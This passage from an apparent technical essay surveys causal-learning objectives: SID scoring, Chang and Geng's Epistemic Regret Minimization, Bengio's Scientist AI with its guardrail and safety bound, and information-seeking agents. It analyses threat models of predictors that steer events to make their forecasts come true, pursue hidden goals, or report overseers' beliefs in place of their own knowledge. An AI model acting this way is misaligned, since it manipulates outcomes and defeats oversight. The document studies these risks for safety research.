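| Someone heats the machine: stops | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Someone stops the machine: hot hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone stops the machine: lamp on | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHD | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SID | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The extra arrow does no harm because, in the passive data, the lamp makes no difference to stops at a given temperature. The graph with the reversed arrow gives wrong answers to three of the six questions, even though it is Markov equivalent to the true graph and fits every thermometer reading. The gap is wider in a five-variable example from Peters and Bühlmann, with an SID of 0 for one extra arrow and 8 for one reversed arrow.

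SID would make a poor reward by itself. Peters and Bühlmann proved that it is zero exactly when the proposed graph contains every true arrow, however many false ones it adds. A system could therefore earn a perfect score by connecting every pair of variables, provided it got the directions right. Each false arrow adds a quantity to estimate from limited data, and SID does not account for this. SHD penalises false arrows, so a designer could use both measures.

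A system that reports a whole equivalence class gets a range of SID scores, which runs from 0 to 3 for the three graphs that fit the thermometer readings. SID also counts trivial and large errors equally. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) uses passive data to measure the size of each error, but it still requires the true graph. SID also assumes that every common cause appears in the true graph, so it can't be used to score a graph of only the lamp and the stop, which is all that an observer without a thermometer could produce.

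Outside simulations, the true causal graph is usually unknown. Lange and Kording point out that interventions turn causal learning into ordinary supervised learning, in which the system predicts the result of an action and then observes it. A designer can score those predictions with a proper scoring rule without scoring the graph itself. Where several graphs remain plausible, they suggest averaging the graphs' predictions. Neither method helps when physical limits, cost or ethics rule out the experiment.

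### Epistemic Regret Minimization

Chang and Geng built their method, Epistemic Regret Minimization (ERM), for use when the causal graph is unknown. The system keeps its own graph of the variables it can observe, with a confidence between 0 and 1 on each arrow. In each episode it states a causal hypothesis, predicts an outcome, acts and logs what happened. An arrow gains a point of support when a hypothesis that includes it predicts the outcome within a set tolerance, and a point against when the error is larger. Its confidence is the share of points in its favour. The system deletes arrows whose confidence falls below one threshold and strengthens those above another.

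This way of counting support is crude when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5, and a system with the lamp model unplugs the lamp for 100 hours, forecasting a stop in each hour with probability 0.18. The error is 0.18 in the 50 hours without a stop, which counts as support for the arrow, and 0.82 in the 50 hours with a stop, which counts against it. The false arrow ends up with a confidence of 0.5, so whether the system keeps it depends on the threshold the designer set.

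The objective that Chang and Geng propose is more exact:

loss = task loss + λ × epistemic regret + μ × consistency penalty

The task loss measures errors in the result. The consistency penalty applies to graphs that contain loops or invalid confidences. Epistemic regret is the KL divergence between the distribution that the graph predicts after an intervention and the one that the system observes. The designer picks the positive weights λ and μ.

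Take a system that holds the lamp model and forces the lamp on. It predicts a stop with probability 0.82, and the true figure is 0.5. The regret is

0.82 ln(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 ln(0.18/0.5) ≈ 0.22 nats

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to about 1.44 bits. Forcing the lamp off gives the same value. When nobody touches the lamp, the task loss is the same as for the heat model, so only the regret term tells the two apart.

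A log score would penalize the same mistake by 0.26 nats, because it weights errors by the true probability of each outcome, while ERM's regret weights them by the probability the model assigns. The choice of score matters most for overconfident models. If a model assigns zero probability to stops after someone forces the lamp off, its expected log penalty is infinite, but its regret is only 0.69 nats.

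Chang and Geng prove that spurious success always leaves some loss, because the regret is above zero whenever the graph gives a wrong answer about an intervention the system carries out. They conclude that training could not settle on such a graph, but this claim is stronger than the proof supports. A positive loss does not guarantee that a small change to the graph will lower it, so a search through graphs can get stuck.

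The observed distribution is reliable only if the system's own control signal sets the variable, independently of whatever normally determines it. Unplugging the lamp on a fixed timetable meets this condition. Unplugging it only when the machine feels hot violates the condition and would make a dark lamp appear to cause stops, because the machine stops in 90% of hot hours. If conditions also stay constant between trials, Chang and Geng's bound on the number of trials implies that 86 unplugged hours are enough to put the observed frequency within 0.16 of the true one with 95% confidence, which is just precise enough to distinguish 50% from 18%.

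For learning across many episodes, they add a reward that needs no answer key:

reward = β × reasoning score + γ × discovery score

The reasoning score compares a graph extracted from the system's written reasoning (its trace) with the smallest graph consistent with the log. It is the number of arrows the graphs share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the log supported the machine's true graph, a trace with the extra arrow from lamp to stop would score 2/3 and one with the reversed arrow 1/3. SID ranks the two traces in the same order, but here the harmless extra arrow still lowers the score. The discovery score rewards a new variable, such as heat, if it explains the association, fits the results of past interventions and is not already implied by the graph.

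### What the separation theorem assumes

Chang and Geng prove, in what they call the separation theorem, that an outcome reward can't rule out the arrow from lamp to stop but that their own method would reject it. After enough interventions, the log contains evidence that forcing the lamp on or off doesn't change the rate of stops. Hypotheses with the false arrow keep producing errors, which trigger a search for a hidden common cause, and the graph converges to the right interventional equivalence class. The theorem guarantees that the system will represent a hidden cause in the right place in the graph, but not that it will identify that cause as heat.

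This result assumes that the system can set the lamp, that it has enough episodes, and that faithfulness holds. Faithfulness means that variables look independent only when the graph makes them so, not because two effects happen to cancel. If heat stopped the machine but also started a fan that prevented exactly as many stops, heat and stops would look unrelated, and the method could miss the connection. Chang and Geng consider faithfulness plausible for the small graphs in their benchmark and less certain elsewhere.

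The theorem also assumes that the two learners get different data. The learner with the ordinary reward only watches the lamp, while the learner with the epistemic reward can switch it on and off. A system rewarded for each hour without a stop could learn much the same thing from its reward if it unplugged the lamp and saw that the stops continued. The advantage the theorem proves may therefore come from the experiments rather than from the objective.

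### Correcting language models' answers

Most of the experiments test whether criticizing a language model's causal reasoning gets it to correct a wrong answer, which is narrower than the objective. The main benchmark, CausalT5K, has 1,360 scenarios, each with a causal claim that the model must accept or reject. Its designers chose cases in which treating a correlation as a cause gives the wrong answer. Some of the expected answers are debatable. For example, all six models accepted that printing money to pay reparations caused the hyperinflation of the Weimar Republic. Chang and Geng agree that the mechanism was real but count the answer as wrong, because nobody observed what would have happened under other policies.

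Each model was shown its wrong answers again. With the control prompt, it was asked whether it was sure. With the other prompt, it was told the answer was wrong and given a critique from the benchmark that explained the flaw. The table shows how often each prompt led to the right answer.

| Model | Wrong answers | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after benchmark critique |
|---|---|---|---|
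| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 235 | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 205 | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 105 | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12 | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 170 | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 24.5% | 77.6% |

The paper's main result is the gains for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, but the comparison heavily favours the critique. The questions have only two possible answers, so telling a model that it was wrong also reveals the right answer. Someone using the method in practice would not know whether the model was wrong, and would not have a ready-made explanation of the flaw.

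In April 2026 Chang and Geng tested these components separately. A second model, GPT-4o, wrote critiques after seeing only the scenario and the first model's reasoning. The researchers also gave the same feedback on about 49 correct answers to see how many the first model would abandon.

| Feedback | GPT-4 Turbo: errors corrected | GPT-4 Turbo: right answers lost | GPT-5.2: errors corrected | GPT-5.2: right answers lost |
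|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Told it was wrong, no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| Told it was wrong, benchmark critique | 89.4% | 6.1% | 92.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o's causal critique | 55.9% | 0% | 93.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o's non-causal critique | 34.5% | 0% | 92.1% | 0% |
| Told it was wrong, GPT-4o's causal critique | 84.7% | 10.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |

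For GPT-4 Turbo, most of the main reported gain came from telling the model that it was wrong. Without that hint, the causal critique corrected only 2.4 percentage points more errors than "Are you sure?" did. In another run, the causal critique corrected 64.1% of errors, compared with 52.9% for "Are you sure?". The causal content seems to matter for this model, since a critique of similar length without causal terms did much worse. In a separate test on 782 errors from a larger version of the benchmark, the causal critique corrected 58.7% and the non-causal one corrected 52.8%.

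GPT-5.2's results are hard to interpret because its error rate on the scenarios rose from 3.7% in February to about 99% in April, with the same prompt and scoring. Chang and Geng suspect that the provider changed the model, and they compare results only within a run. The model also stopped resisting the question "Are you sure?", and its correction rate rose from 24.5% to 93.8%. That resistance was half the evidence that strong reasoning models need causal critique, so the evidence now comes largely from GPT-4 Turbo, an older model.

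Neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one when critiqued without the hint. This is an advantage, although zero out of 49 is compatible with a true rate of such changes of up to about 6%. Tone also mattered in a test of 1,000 scenarios per model, where replacing a polite critic with an authoritative one reduced correct answers by 16 for GPT-3.5 and 7 for Gemini but increased them by 6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

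The same weakness appears outside CausalT5K. On 500 intervention questions from CLadder, an independent benchmark, five models got between 31% and 48% wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. Chang and Geng interpret this as models using associations to answer questions about interventions. Published CLadder results for GPT-4 only partly fit that interpretation. With a prompt that guided it through causal reasoning, GPT-4 scored 83.4% on association questions and 67.5% on intervention questions. Without the prompt, it scored about 63% on both, which suggests general difficulty with the questions.

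### Grading the written reasoning

Scoring a language model's causal structure requires extracting that structure, and the obvious source is the model's trace. Extraction is workable but imperfect. In an audit of 50 traces, the extracted graphs contained 82% of the arrows they should have, and 91% of the arrows they contained were correct. The most common problem was that the model relied on a causal step without naming the variables.

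Judging the quality of the extracted graph is harder. Chang and Geng had a judge model assess 102 of GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers, once with the full scenario and trace and once with only the graph. It found associations presented as causes in 36.3% of cases with the scenario and 13.7% without, and the two sets of verdicts agreed no better than chance. They take this as evidence against the worry that the judge simply passes on the answer. It also means that the grade depends on what the judge knows about the subject. For example, a judge that does not know machines overheat would find no fault in a graph with one arrow from lamp to stop.

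More seriously, the reasoning score did not pick out right answers. For each scenario, Chang and Geng chose the highest-scoring of several attempts. For GPT-4o, this gave an accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 81.1% for choosing at random and 84.8% for choosing a right answer whenever there was one. Results for the other models were similar. Chang and Geng prefer the explanation that sound reasoning and right answers are separate qualities, but they concede that the score may contain no useful signal. The first explanation is hard to accept because the benchmark's designers built it so that reaching the right answer would require sound causal reasoning.

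A judge's scores for reasoning can also improve much more than the accuracy of the answers. When GPT-4o retried 466 scenarios it had got wrong, the judge found associations presented as causes in 10.3% of cases under the full method and 60.3% under a deliberately corrupted version, but accuracy differed by only 7.7 points.

Finally, the trace may not show what produced the answer, as Chang and Geng acknowledge. In one test, they required models to draw a causal graph before answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo drew one every time, yet its rate of corrected errors fell from 96.6% to 84.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 80.0% to 84.8%, so drawing the graph may help some models reason. But if training rewarded the graph, a model could learn to draw good graphs without changing how it answers.

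### The simulation and the missing test

Only one experiment met the theorem's conditions, and it did not involve a language model. Chang and Geng simulated an environment in which a hidden variable drives both X and Y, but neither causes the other. Over 500 episodes, a learner with an outcome reward became 99% confident in the false causal link. With the epistemic reward, a learner's confidence in that link fell to about 1% within roughly 50 episodes. Total regret averaged 349 for the outcome learner and 8.8 for the epistemic one. Chang and Geng report this as a 38-fold difference, although these averages give nearly 40. When they erased the epistemic learner's memory between episodes, its regret rose to 67.

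The size of the ratio means little by itself. The outcome learner's regret grows steadily with every episode while the epistemic learner's levels off, so a longer simulation would have produced a larger ratio. As in the theorem, the epistemic learner could learn from the results of interventions.

Chang and Geng kept the models' weights fixed and used the feedback only to change prompts and choose among reasoning strategies, so they did not train any language model end to end on the ERM objective. All the evidence for the method so far seems to come from Chang and Geng. A direct test would train two copies of a model in an environment where both can intervene, give both the same experimental results, and add the regret term to the objective of only one.

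## Training a predictor towards justified belief

Chang and Geng keep the task reward and add a term for accuracy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors first proposed Scientist AI, a system trained with no task reward. Its only objective would be to bring its stated probabilities close to the beliefs that its data justify. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

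Bengio and colleagues object to training language models to imitate text that people wrote for their own purposes, and to then training them on human approval. They argue that either stage can give a system goals that nobody specified, which they call implicit agency.

The central component is a predictor, Q, which takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A second model, the explainer, proposes hidden causes for the predictor to consider. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, determines which answers to release.

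### Rewriting the sources

If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained to imitate that text would reproduce them. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose rewriting each source before training so that every record is true, which they call contextualization. For example, the false statement "The Sun revolves around the Earth" could become "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth," which is true.

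Each record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date. Anything doubtful is recorded as a communication act, and *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) treats even the claims in scientific papers this way. Text that asserts nothing, such as "Hello!", becomes a record that someone said it.

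With only these records, the predictor might learn who says what without learning who is right. Whenever a record shows someone asserting X, the explainer must therefore include "X is true" among the possible causes of the assertion. Whether X is true is a latent variable, meaning the data do not show its value directly. The explainer can propose other latent variables, such as the writer's motives or a shared source, and the predictor assigns each a probability. Those probabilities affect how well the system accounts for the record, so training adjusts them even for claims that nobody has measured.

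### One claim in three reports

Suppose a manager's memo, a technician's note and a newsletter article at the plant all state that the lamp causes the stops. After rewriting, the dataset holds three records of the form "A claimed X". Suppose the prior probability of X is 50%, with the heat model as the alternative. Because the lamp and the stops so often coincide, a writer might make this claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false.

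If the writers reached their views independently, the reports favour X by (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19 to 1, and the posterior is 95%. The explainer might also propose that the technician and the newsletter copied the memo. In that case only the memo counts as evidence, and the posterior is 73%. If copying and independence start out equally likely, the three matching reports make copying the more likely of the two:

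| Hidden cause | Probability before the reports | Probability after the reports | Probability of X, given this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writers worked independently | 50% | 33% | 95% |
| Two writers copied the memo | 50% | 67% | 73% |

The answer is the weighted average, 0.33 × 0.95 + 0.67 × 0.73, or about 80%. In the full design, the explainer supplies the statements in this table and the predictor supplies every probability. Since no system could consider every possible hidden cause, the predictor would average over a few sets that the explainer samples.

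More matching reports do not make the claim more credible here. If there were a hundred, and the later writers had either all copied the memo or all worked alone, the posterior probability of X would be 73%, because a hundred independent writers would almost never all agree. A measurement has more effect. If someone unplugs the lamp for ten hours and the machine stops in five of them, that result is about 14 times less probable under the lamp model than under the heat model. Combined with the three reports, it lowers the probability of X from 80% to 22%. A model trained to imitate the plant's documents would probably still give the lamp as the cause, because most of the documents do.

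### Why the target is a posterior

The target is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the fixed dataset of n records and P₀ is a prior over causal models that favours those with short descriptions. The training objective J must be zero when Q equals Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. Unlike a scoring rule, which compares forecasts with outcomes, J has to measure the distance to a belief that nobody can compute exactly.

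Bengio and colleagues describe what J must achieve but do not give a complete formula for it. J should penalise inconsistent answers. For example, a predictor that gave the probabilities in the table but answered 95% when asked directly about X would break the rules of probability. But many wrong sets of beliefs are consistent, so J must also tie the answers to the prior and the data.

Training can't aim at the truth because the trainers don't know it. Before anyone unplugged the lamp, a predictor that answered 5% would have scored worse than one that gave the justified 80%, even though 5% was closer to the truth.

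This choice has a technical advantage because the prior and the dataset fix the posterior for every question, including questions about events that haven't happened yet. Bengio and colleagues say that this turns the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment into an optimisation problem. More computation brings Q closer to Pₙ, and more data can bring Pₙ closer to the truth.

The second step also assumes that the true causal model is among those the prior allows, that the data are informative enough, and that the future follows the same mechanisms as the past. If the data can't distinguish between two causal models, as with the watcher who never touches the lamp, both remain in the posterior.

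The concession matters most for safety, because the proposal also uses the posterior to judge which predictors are dangerous. If the records contain no sign of a hazard, a perfectly trained predictor will miss it and still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee, along with datasets chosen to mislead.

### Consequence invariance

A forecaster who can influence events can be accurate without understanding them. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. The same could happen at the machine if operators shut it down whenever the system forecast a stop. Every such forecast would come true, so selecting systems for their accuracy after release would favour one that always forecast a stop.

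Consequence invariance requires that training never select a predictor for the effects its predictions would have once deployed. The objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model must depend only on the prior and the fixed dataset. This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world results. Fornasiere and colleagues also exclude objectives that reward anticipated future performance, since a system could improve its expected performance by planning to influence events.

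The predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. Training therefore treats a released answer as an intervention and includes questions such as "If the system released a forecast of 82%, how likely would a stop be?" No training signal passes back through the released value. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

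Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build this into the objective:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first term fits beliefs about mechanisms to the records. The second trains forecasts to agree with those beliefs, and sg, for "stop gradient", prevents this second term from changing the beliefs. An error in forecasting the plant's future therefore could not change what the predictor believes about heat and lamps. This construction has not yet been shown to meet the formal definition.

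That definition uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle σ rearranges possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such shuffle. If the prior can't tell two futures apart, the predictor must treat them alike.

Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right on a number line. Any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will move right becomes accurate once it is made. A predictor could therefore steer the counter towards +5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a move to the right whenever it is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. All these forecasts would be accurate. But swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so the forecast of "right" at −3 must equal the forecast of "left" at +3. The steering rule gives 75% for the first and 25% for the second, so the definition excludes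 it.

A rule that steers towards 0 from both sides passes, because it is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. They also say that a violation would be hard to detect from a predictor's answers alone.

### The guardrail and the safety bound

An honest answer can still be harmful, so the scaffold checks each one before releasing it. The predictor estimates the probability p of a harmful event H if the answer is released and if it isn't. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a recipe would yield a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold releases nothing.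 If the risk without an answer were 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 3.75.

This guardrail relies on the predictor that it guards. A predictor that underestimates harm would let its own dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

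P(dangerous predictor at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If we sorted randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands by their loss (the value of J) before training, R_shell would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. Training can multiply the dangerous share within a band by at most C_bad. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

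The bound holds because, within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the share before, and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall share is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either. The bound is useful only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell. In this example, a C_bad of one billion would give a bound of 100%.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm requires it to approve 100 dangerous turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They use this calculation only to convey scale, and the theorem does not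 assume independence.

However, almost all of that number comes from assuming that the errors are independent. If a single flaw, such as underrating harm that builds up slowly, caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. A network computes all its answers with the same weights, so its errors seem likely to share causes.

An appendix uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. It treats a predictor's errors as a vector in a space with roughly one dimension per query. Suppose there are a million dimensions, and harm depends on 10,000 of them. A vector pointing in a random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in those 10,000 dimensions, and the chance of 2% or more is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. This estimate assumes that errors point in random directions, and Bengio and colleagues note that it can break down if harmful errors lie along directions that barely change the loss.

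The argument for a small C_bad depends on consequence invariance. In his talk, Bengio used the game of Go to show how rare goal-directed behaviour is among random policies. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Reinforcement learning still finds winning play because it rewards wins. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

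A predictor could, for example, accidentally underestimate rare harms and receive almost no penalty, just as the lamp model is penalized little for being wrong about the rare hour when the lamp is unplugged. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give questions about harm at least a minimum weight.

Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors within one narrow band of loss, but failing to find any would not confirm it. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers would also learn little from simple sampling about the low-loss bands where training should end.

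### What the mathematics establishes

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". Those conditions include the smallness of the two factors. The main claims have different standings:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
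| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if a finite C_bad exists |
| Confident answers that the posterior does not support become rare | Proved, if the predictor converges to the posterior |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Informal argument |
| Hidden facts play a central part in the best explanations of what people say | Assumption with supporting arguments |
| Statements about hidden facts keep their intended meaning | Assumption with supporting arguments |
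| The exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumption |

The final assumption is necessary because the guardrail checks one answer at a time, and thousands of answers that each raise the risk by slightly less than α could together exceed the limit for the whole deployment. A designer would need to spread a risk budget across all the answers, which Bengio and colleagues leave for later work.

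If that assumption holds and the predictor reaches the posterior, safety follows without any claim about C_bad. The bound applies before the predictor reaches the posterior, when training might pass through dangerous predictors. It covers the risks from a single predictor's own hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor.

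### Eliciting latent knowledge

An accurate model helps people only if its answers report what it has learned. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose a system has learned that heat stops the machine, but the plant's staff blame the lamp. The staff train the system to answer questions, and they mark its answers. It could learn to report its own model or to predict what the staff would say. Both strategies get full marks wherever the staff are right, but predicting the staff's answer scores higher when the question is what stops the machine.

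Adding more marked questions doesn't solve this if the staff can't check the answers that matter. Bengio explains that a conventional probabilistic model learns what a variable means from its observed values, and a hidden cause has none.

The proposal is to name hidden causes in the same natural language as observed facts. A user can then ask for the probability that the lamp causes the stops, instead of the probability that an engineer would say so. Language models already handle new sentences built from familiar words, and Bengio expects the predictor to generalise similarly, from statements whose truth it has seen to those whose truth nobody has observed.

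He aims for something weaker than a solution to ELK, in which the system classes each statement as true, false or unknown. With enough data and computation, the answers "true" and "false" should be reliable, but the system may still answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. This can be enough for a guardrail, because the scaffold can block any action that the system does not confidently class as safe.

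Future harm is rarely certain either way, so Bengio asks about its probability instead. Given the prior and the data, the statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, so the system can be confident about it even when it is uncertain whether the harm will occur.

Bengio and colleagues use a tolerance ρ to define the failure they want to avoid. At ρ = 0.1, the predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%. They prove that such failures become rare during training, but they assume that the predictor converges to the posterior. A predictor close to the posterior can't be much more confident than the posterior is, so the result follows largely from that assumption. They also don't prove how quickly the failures become rare, so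 a designer can't use the result to work out how much training is enough.

They admit that a network could hold knowledge in a form it can't express in words, and that the explainer would not bring out such knowledge. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he instead named the risk that the meaning of a hidden variable might drift.

The three reports show how that could happen. The phrase "the lamp causes the stops" might come to mean "people at the plant believe that the lamp causes the stops". That belief would explain the memo, the note and the article very well, and the system would again be predicting what people say.

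The defence is that the same phrase also has to fit the measurements. The staff's belief doesn't explain why the machine kept stopping with the lamp unplugged, so a predictor that used the phrase in this sense would explain the records less well. This defence is weakest on subjects where people make many claims and few measurements, such as other people's intentions. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to be uncertain in such cases. They propose checking for drift by asking about the same claim in factual and reported form, and testing whether the answers stay the same when the claim is paraphrased or translated.

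### Deciding what counts as a fact

Bengio and colleagues set requirements for contextualization but do not provide a finished algorithm. They also leave the boundary between the two kinds of record unsettled. Their definition of a fact covers only measurements, program outputs and proven statements, but their own example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, and LawZero's example is that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both statements are true, but each is a conclusion from many measurements, so someone must decide which conclusions are secure enough to count as facts.

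Recording a claim as a fact would be a serious mistake, because Bayesian updating treats observed facts as certain. If "the lamp causes the stops" entered the dataset as a fact, ten hours with the lamp unplugged could not lower its probability. If it were recorded as the manager's claim, it would remain open to doubt. Bengio and colleagues therefore record statements as claims by default and recommend checks for suspicious records.

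The reported form also gives some protection against sabotage. A planted document would count as evidence that somebody wrote it, and its claims would have to compete with other explanations. An attacker who corrupted the rewriting program could get around this.

### Computation and hidden goals

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over every causal model that language can describe, so a designer should leave a margin for error. If the predictor's estimates are within 0.03 of the posterior, an estimate below 0.07 shows that the posterior risk is below 0.10. The designer must know the size of the error to choose the margin, but Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

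Training could also produce a network that pursues a goal internally and predicts well as a means to it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to reveal its planning in the explainer's statements or make coordinated errors about harm. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. The explainer's statements offer only partial protection, because a network's goals might not appear in words. The argument about coordinated errors relies on the safety bound, so it is only as strong as the case that the bound's two factors are small.

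*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online essay that predates the 2026 paper, makes the broader objection that a Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents, and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. It also questions how a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly addresses this by including the system's released predictions among the variables it models.

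### Cost, timing and evidence

Many users want AI systems that act, but a predictor only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues would put the ability to act in the scaffold, which people can inspect, and have the predictor check proposed actions. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The published bound does not cover such an agent.

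Wiblin also reports the objection that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and are so expensive to match. Bengio replies that Scientist AI need not cost more than current systems and that developers could build it in stages. He told 80,000 Hours that the approach requires changing only the training objective and how the data are processed.

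Those changes could still be expensive. Bengio and colleagues argue that the design could in principle match a language model's predictive ability with the same architecture, data and computation, but they have not tested this. Their safety argument assumes that the predictor starts from random weights, so a developer relying on it could not adapt an existing language model. They suggest that experiments with an adapted model could nevertheless show whether the new objective improves reasoning and safety.

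LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained predictor. The one experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the main components at scale. In a small but useful early experiment, researchers could plant a false claim in many documents, include a few measurements that contradict it, and compare a predictor trained on the rewritten records with one trained on the original text.

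## Choosing what to observe

LawZero's predictor would learn from a fixed dataset, which may lack the evidence needed to distinguish the lamp model from the heat model. A system that can act can gather that evidence itself. In active learning, the learner chooses its next observation, so an epistemic objective rewards an action more if its result is likely to teach the learner something.

### Expected information gain

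Let θ stand for what the system doesn't know (here, which model of the machine is true), x for an experiment and y for its outcome. The expected information gain is the average amount by which the outcome will reduce uncertainty about θ:

EIG(x) = E[log p(θ | y, x) − log p(θ)]

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, give a second form that is often easier to calculate. By Bayes' rule, p(θ | y, x)/p(θ) equals p(y | θ, x)/p(y | x), so

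EIG(x) = E[log p(y | θ, x) − log p(y | x)]
= H(y | x) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ, x)

The gain is therefore the entropy of the outcome minus the average of its entropy under each hypothesis. The subtracted term is the uncertainty due to noise, which would remain even if the system knew the right hypothesis.

Suppose the system starts by assigning equal probability to the lamp model and the heat model. If it forces the lamp on, the probability of a stop is 0.82 under the lamp model and 0.5 under the heat model, so the system's overall forecast is 0.66. That forecast has an entropy of 0.925 bits. The entropy is 0.680 bits under the lamp model and 1 bit under the heat model, for an average of 0.840 bits. The table compares this experiment with two alternatives, with all values in bits.

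| Action | Entropy of the outcome | Average entropy under each model | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the lamp to light by itself, then see if the machine stops | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0 |
| Force the lamp on, then see if the machine stops | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.085 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for the entropy of its observations would keep tossing the coin, while one rewarded for information gain would force the lamp on.

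A gain of 0.085 bits removes 8.5% of the 1 bit of uncertainty about which model is true. On average, about 20 such trials would move the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of the true model.

The expected gain also depends on the probabilities the system already assigns to each model. If it gives the lamp model 99%, the expected gain from forcing the lamp on is only about 0.004 bits, and if it has ruled out the heat model, the expected gain is zero. A system made overconfident by the reward entrenchment that Chang and Geng describe would therefore assign little value to the experiment that could correct it.

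### Knowledge-seeking agents

The theory of agents driven only by information grew out of work on AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) explains that such an agent eventually judges its policy good enough and stops exploring, even if a better one exists. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that needs no reward from a teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible.

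Let ξ(e) be the probability that the agent gives to its next observation e, averaged over all its hypotheses. Aslanides compares three versions of the agent:

| Agent | Reward for observing e | What the agent maximises on average |
|---|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e) | −Σ ξ(e)² |
| Shannon | −log ξ(e) | Entropy of the next observation |
| Kullback–Leibler | Fall in the entropy of its beliefs | Expected information gain |

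The Square and Shannon agents seek observations that they consider improbable. This works in a deterministic world because each hypothesis predicts exactly one outcome. The average entropy under each hypothesis is then zero, and all the entropy of the outcome comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. Orseau proved that both agents are asymptotically optimal in such worlds, meaning that over time each comes to collect its own kind of reward as well as any policy could.

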